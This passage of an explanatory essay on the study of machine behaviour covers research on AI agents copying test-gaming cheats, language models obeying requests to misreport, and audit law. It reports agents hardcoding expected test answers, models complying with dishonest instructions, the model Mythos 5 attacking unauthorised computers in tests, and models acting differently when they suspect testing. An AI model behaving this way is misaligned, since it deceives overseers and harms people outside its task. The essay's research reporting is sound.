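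The record might have spread cheating by showing agents how to cheat or by showing them that cheating was allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat under different labels. In one experiment, 96 per cent copied a cheat that the record marked as accepted, but only 68 per cent did so when the record also included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, lone agents had no example to copy. When a single sentence told them that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Permission therefore matters, but an example seems to matter too, because when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

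Whether this counts as social learning depends partly on how long the effect lasts. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they were still in the same conversation. Agents that had seen an empty record cheated 32 per cent of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, barely above that baseline. The models' trained networks did not change. The cheating spread from agent to agent, but most of the effect disappeared when the conversation ended, so it is far from a culture that passes between generations. Vaid leaves open what would happen if accepted cheats entered a shared memory or the training data of later models.

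Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the final share was 12 per cent. In teams, however, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label.

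The total of 20,111 agents overstates how broad the evidence is, because Vaid counted an agent again in each round and about four-fifths of the total were sessions of a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. The spread of cheating through networks also depended on the task, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on the other problem Vaid gave them. Behaviour varied between models too, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

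Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the experiments cannot show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which agents seem to have picked up bad behaviour from a shared message board. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted cheating agents more than it caused agents to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter chose what each agent saw.

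### Machines with people

Rahwan and colleagues divided the hybrid scale into three parts. In the first, machines shape people, as when a news feed changes what its readers believe. In the second, people shape machines by designing them and producing the data that trains them. In the third, which they call "co-behaviour", people and machines shape each other at the same time. Their example is a street where driverless cars and human drivers adjust to one another.

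As an example of machines improving how people work together, the review cites a 2017 experiment by Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis, who was also one of the review's 23 authors. They recruited 4,000 people for 230 online groups. Each group filled a network of 20 positions, and in most groups bots held three of them. Each player chose one of three colours and could see only the colours of immediate neighbours. The group won if, within five minutes, no two neighbours had the same colour. Some bots always picked the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours, while others picked at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The best arrangement put bots with 10 per cent randomness in central positions, which cut the median time to a solution by 55.6 per cent compared with groups of people only.

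It seems odd that mistakes should help, but a small example shows how they can:

1. Ann and Ben are neighbours, and both are green. Ann's other neighbours are a red bot and a blue player, so she will clash with somebody whichever colour she picks. Ben is in the same position. Neither gains by moving, and the group is stuck one clash short of winning.
2. The bot has no clash and no reason to move, but it happens to pick green at random. This makes things worse, because Ann now clashes with both Ben and the bot.
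3. None of Ann's neighbours is red any more, so she switches to red, and both clashes disappear.
4. The bot's only other neighbour is blue, so the bot can stay green. The group has won.

People rarely make the move in step 2 because it looks like a mistake to them. Too much randomness doesn't help either, because a bot that keeps changing colour also disrupts arrangements that were already right. Shirado and Christakis found that the bots also helped players who weren't their neighbours, because people changed how they played with one another.

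This explains the mechanism well for a game in which everyone wants the same result and a bad move wastes a few seconds, but a car that changed lanes at random one time in ten would be dangerous. A later experiment, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), placed 1,024 people in 64 networks to play a game that tempts players to live off others' contributions. When bots changed who was connected to whom, cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent. How well bots promote cooperation in general is still disputed, according to *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, a 2025 experiment on how people play against bots.

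Machines can also make people behave worse. Köbis, Rahwan, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments, most of them on a game in which people report die rolls and earn more for higher numbers. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported ten rolls themselves or had a simple program do it for them. About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote the program's rules and about 50 per cent of those who chose example data to train it. Among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results.

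Köbis and colleagues attribute this to deniability. Someone who writes the rule "report a six whatever the roll" has to state the lie explicitly, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how. This is plausible, but the design of the dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have appeared honest about 14 per cent of the time, close to the 15 per cent observed. The researchers found the same pattern when they relabelled the ends of the dial and when they compared the totals reported, but random choices would also have raised the totals. The fall in honesty from 95 to 15 per cent probably reflects both a greater willingness to cheat and some carelessness about a bonus of at most 60 cents.

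Later studies found stronger results on obedience. People wrote instructions in plain English for either a human or a language model to carry out. They asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans in the die game, and only slightly more often in a game about declaring income for tax. But human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, even though they were paid to comply. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's request reduced the models' compliance most. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had much less effect on the three newer models.

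In a supplementary study relevant to Tinbergen's question about function, Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing its past reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If customers chose products this way, machines that cheat would have an advantage in the market.

These findings all come from simplified games with American participants, and the models are now old. Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found this effect in a game where players must contribute to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. One important difference between the games is that cheating on a die roll pays whatever other people do, whereas a player who contributes too little to the fund may lose along with everyone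 else.

### Has anyone measured a feedback loop?

In the die game, people influenced the machine and it acted for them, but it learned nothing from the result. Rahwan and colleagues saw an urgent need to study machines that do learn from such results. People increasingly use algorithms to make decisions, which then become training data for the same algorithms. The researchers called for long-term studies of these feedback loops in natural settings.

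Predictive policing can create a feedback loop. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police happen to have recorded slightly more in one. A program trained on the records sends more patrols there. The patrols find more crime because there are more of them, and the new records make the district look even worse. Using a mathematical model of a police force, Danielle Ensign and colleagues, whose paper the review cites, showed that such a loop can keep escalating whatever the true crime rates are, and that correcting the data for where the patrols went can prevent it. They did not measure the effect in a real police force.

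None of the six main studies above measured a complete loop either, but other researchers have measured parts of one. In laboratory experiments with 1,401 people, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot trained an algorithm on slightly biased judgements, such as whether a set of faces looked more sad than happy. The algorithm exaggerated the bias, and people who then worked with it became more biased themselves. Hiromu Yakura, Rahwan and colleagues found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some of those speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write. The study also measured only the influence of machines on people, not how the changed speech affects later models.

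OpenAI's flattering chatbot came closer to a natural feedback loop, since users' ratings helped train a model that the same users then talked to. The company withdrew the model within days, too soon to show whether its flattery would have changed the next round of ratings.

To measure a whole loop, researchers would need to record what people decide with a machine's help, retrain the machine on those decisions, and then see how the people and the machine have changed. They would also need a comparison group. A bank, for example, could have its staff assess a random tenth of loan applicants without the algorithm, and train a second version on those decisions alone. If the two versions grew more different over several rounds of training, the loop would be the likely cause. Only the bank could run this experiment, though an outside researcher could analyse the results.

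## Who studies machine behaviour now, and what access do they have?

Rahwan and colleagues ended their review with several conditions for the field's success. Scientists from different disciplines would have to work together. Universities and government funders could help by designing large studies that everyone would trust as neutral. Experiments on live systems would need ethical oversight, because changing a system while people are using it may harm them. Researchers would also need to know whether they could face lawsuits or prosecution for breaking a platform's terms of service.

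The legal condition matters because audits often involve deception. To find out how a hiring website ranks women, an auditor may have to create profiles for fictitious women, and the terms of such sites usually forbid fake accounts.

### Is it a crime to lie to a website?

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It is mainly a law against hacking, but it covers any computer connected to the internet. If authorisation depends on a website's terms of service, anyone who breaks them by giving a false name may be committing a federal crime.

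Rahwan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the law was unclear on this point. One of them, Alan Mislove, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had been suing the US government over it since 2016, along with his colleague Christo Wilson, two other researchers and a journalism organisation. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Sandvig v. Barr*, Mislove and Wilson wanted to post fictitious jobs on hiring sites, create fictitious job seekers, and test whether the sites' algorithms ranked them differently by race, gender or age. Each fake profile and advert would state that it was not real, so that nobody wasted time on it. This statement might affect how an algorithm ranked a profile, but the comparison would probably still be valid if every profile carried it.

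Mislove testified that he worried about exposing his students to prosecution. A senior Justice Department official testified that he did not expect a prosecution on similar facts, but that one was not impossible. In March 2020 the court held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. It then dismissed the case as moot because the planned research was legal, and did not decide whether the constitutional right to free speech protects such research. Mislove and Wilson got the answer they wanted, but the decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) pointed out. Website owners can also still bring civil lawsuits, according to the consultancy DisputeSoft.

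The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly a year later, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), as the Congressional Research Service explains. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to search a police database for licence plate information. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The court held by six votes to three that he had not broken the Act, because he already had access to the information. The majority treated authorisation as a gate that is either up or down, so a user's motive does not matter if the gate is up.

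In a footnote, however, the court declined to say whether a written rule can close the gate or only technology, such as a password, can. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the problem with an employee who plays solitaire at work. If the employer's policy limits the computer to business purposes, the employee is not breaking the law. If the policy puts the games folder off limits, the employee might in theory be breaking it, even if the folder has no password. The ruling could also be read to let a company close the gate by sending someone a letter telling them to stop. The law is therefore least certain for auditors who have received such a letter.

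Federal agencies have since reduced the risk a little further. In 2022 the Justice Department announced it would stop bringing charges under the Act for good-faith security research, CyberScoop reported, though a later administration could reverse that policy. In 2024 the US Copyright Office said that common methods of testing AI systems do not violate the part of copyright law often used against security researchers, according to Alger (2024).

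When an AI agent browses a website for a user, it can be unclear who is legally accessing the site. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an injunction against Perplexity, according to Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026). Comet's agent sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which tell it where to go next. Because those servers never contact Amazon's, the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. This was the first appeals court decision on how computer-access laws apply to such agents, and the judges limited it to the facts before them.

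By the same reasoning, a researcher who sends an agent to audit an online shop is the person accessing the shop, and bears whatever legal risk remains. Responsibility is less clear when an agent attacks a computer that nobody told it to attack, as Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) noted that many people were asking who is responsible after a series of such stories. The Act punishes only intentional access, so there may be no crime in such cases.

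Ethical oversight matters more if the law has such a gap, but the usual system of university ethics boards suits these cases badly because it mainly protects people who take part in a study. When an agent targets a stranger's software project, the stranger has not agreed to take part, and the researchers may not know in advance that the stranger exists.

### Do researchers have a right to look?

The American rulings only protect researchers from punishment, whereas Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act obliges some companies to give them data. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers apply to a national regulator for internal data that would help them study risks to society, such as harm to elections or public health. They must belong to a research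 organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the company has to provide the data or ask for the request to be changed. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025.

The same article requires platforms to let qualified researchers use data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing this access, including through terms of service that barred researchers from collecting public data. In the American cases, by contrast, researchers had feared punishment for breaking a platform's terms.

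Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act leaves out much of what Rahwan and colleagues wanted. It gives researchers records of what a platform has done, but doesn't let them change the news feed of a random half of its users and compare the results. It covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the chatbot, or a service that includes it, as a very large platform or search engine.

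Outside researchers need the developer's permission to study most AI models. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which summarises a 2024 study of seven leading developers, found that companies often blocked safety research by imposing restrictive terms or suspending researchers who reported flaws. A suspension stops the researcher's study. Some of the seven companies may have changed their policies since.

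The Stanford study called for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish research done in good faith, and the Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to protect such work. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). It protects researchers only from companies that adopt it. CyberScoop describes it as covering unintended behaviour that can affect security, which clearly includes a chatbot leaking passwords but may not include one giving women worse career advice.

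### Who uses the name, and who uses the four questions?

Rahwan's group has come closest to the neutral funding that the review asked for. His Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin belongs to the Max Planck Society, which gets most of its money from Germany's federal and state governments. The centre has concentrated on hybrid human-machine behaviour. It measured people at least as much as machines in its experiments on delegated cheating and its study of ChatGPT's favourite words in academic talks. In "Machine Culture" (2023), Levin Brinkmann, Rahwan and colleagues reversed the review's question about evolution, asking how intelligent machines change the way human culture varies, spreads and survives.

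Other researchers who cite the review have mostly replaced ethology with human psychology. In *Machine Psychology* (2024, first version 2023), Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues credit Rahwan and colleagues with the case for borrowing from ethology, but argue that language models can be tested in plain language, which can "enhance or replace" the simpler methods used on animals. They model their approach on controlled psychological experiments, in which the experimenter decides in advance what a system would do with and without a certain ability, then rules out other explanations for the result. Failing a test does not prove that the ability is missing, since people who can do arithmetic still make mistakes.

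"Replace" is too strong a word, because what Mythos 5 said about attacking did not match what it did. Hagendorff and colleagues themselves distrust what models report about their own personality or morals, because the answers change with the wording of the question. A language model's training data may also include the tests used to study it, a problem that ethologists don't have with animals. GPT-3, a model from 2020, showed some of the reasoning biases that psychologists have found in people, while later models mostly did not. The later models may have reasoned better, or they may have been trained on the published tests.

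*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), by a group at Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, names the *Nature* review as a foundation but calls such earlier work largely conceptual. It keeps the review's three scales: individual agents, groups of agents, and agents with people. For individual agents, it replaces the four questions with a scheme from social cognitive theory, a branch of human psychology, that divides influences on behaviour into inner traits, surroundings and feedback. The scheme covers much of mechanism and development but has no obvious place for function, such as the market pressure that may keep a chatbot flattering its users.

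Comparisons with people also shape how the group reports its findings. In its table of research on individual agents, seven of the 12 conclusions about inner traits begin with "human-like". The table lists one study of emotion and decisions twice, once as showing that emotion affects models as it affects people and once as showing that it doesn't. The study may have found both in different tasks, but the label "human-like" is too vague for readers to tell which tasks gave which result.

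The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, opens its chapter on behaviour with the 2019 definition of the field. The chapter groups the research by human social abilities: conversation, strategy, understanding other minds and moral judgement. It is more cautious about the comparison, and repeatedly raises the question of whether a test made for people measures the same thing in a machine. One of its examples is *taarof*, a Persian custom in which the polite response to an offer is often the opposite of the direct one. In one study, 84.5 per cent of a model's responses were polite by a standard measure, but only 41.7 per cent were culturally correct.

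Researchers also take up these ideas without using the name. In *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) call for a science of AI agent behaviour and cite Tinbergen's 1963 article. They don't cite the *Nature* review, although two of the three work at the MIT Media Lab, where Rahwan and Cebrian developed it. They also explain more exactly why benchmarks miss things. If two agents, π₁ and π₂, get the same score, M(π₁) = M(π₂), but differ in some property φ that matters, so that φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂), the score fails to identify that property. A behavioural test is a further measure B, taken from the record of what the agents did, for which B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂) whenever φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂).

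For example, two agents may each edit a faulty program so that it passes every test, one by fixing the fault and the other by writing in the answers the tests expect. Both get the same score, but the size and structure of their edits may distinguish them. The definition is clear but easy to satisfy, since a complete log of everything the agents did would often meet it without helping anyone decide what to look for. Researchers also have to think of a property before they can measure it, and Rahwan and colleagues were most concerned about behaviour that nobody had thought to measure.

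Cherep and colleagues do not organise their programme by Tinbergen's questions either. They propose work on sequences of actions, controlled environments and groups of agents. Among these successors, the exception is He and colleagues, who adapted all four questions for interpretability researchers in 2024. Convenience is one likely reason the others do not organise their work this way. Psychology offers hundreds of ready-made tests that a researcher can type into a chatbot. To study function or evolution, the researcher needs to know which versions a company tried, which it dropped and why, and companies seldom publish this.

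### Do builders still study their own systems?

Rahwan et al. complained that the people who build AI systems lacked training in the study of behaviour, but that complaint is weaker now. *Machine Psychology*, a paper on how to study language models, has eight authors, four of whom worked at Google DeepMind. Its advice on controls and hypotheses is what Rahwan et al. hoped behavioural scientists would bring. However, half of its authors worked for a company that sells language models.

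University research has such ties too. Cherep and colleagues received funding from Amazon and the telecoms company SK Telecom, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave them free use of models for earlier experiments. In one of those experiments, AI shopping agents were far more sensitive than people to prices, ratings and nudges. Amazon has an obvious interest in what sways a shopping agent. The researchers disclosed the funding, and there is no sign that it affected the results, but it is not the neutral funding that the review described.

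Developers know the most about their own models, but their published accounts can leave out the most useful tests. For example, only OpenAI could have tested which of its changes to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, and it reported no such test.

After the July incident, Anthropic published an assessment of its own models' conduct, while the AI Security Institute, a government body, put eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through the same scenarios. Companies have less reason to make such comparisons. The institute's results showed that the attacks were not limited to one company's models, but it had no access to the training details that might have explained them. The institute also had a stake in the findings, since the attacks had happened in its own tests, under settings it had chosen.

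University researchers usually have the least access and work more slowly, so the models in the Köbis experiments were out of date within a year or two. But these researchers are good at studying people, and Köbis and colleagues could compare the machines' obedience with people's. Outsiders now do much more of this research than the review found in 2019, but developers still decide most of what outsiders can see.

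Access matters more now that models often suspect they are being tested, as several did in the AI Security Institute's simulations. Good behaviour in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret, because a model may attack more readily if it thinks its targets are fake. A ranking of models may partly reflect how suspicious each one was. Researchers could check laboratory results against records of ordinary use, but the developers hold those records.
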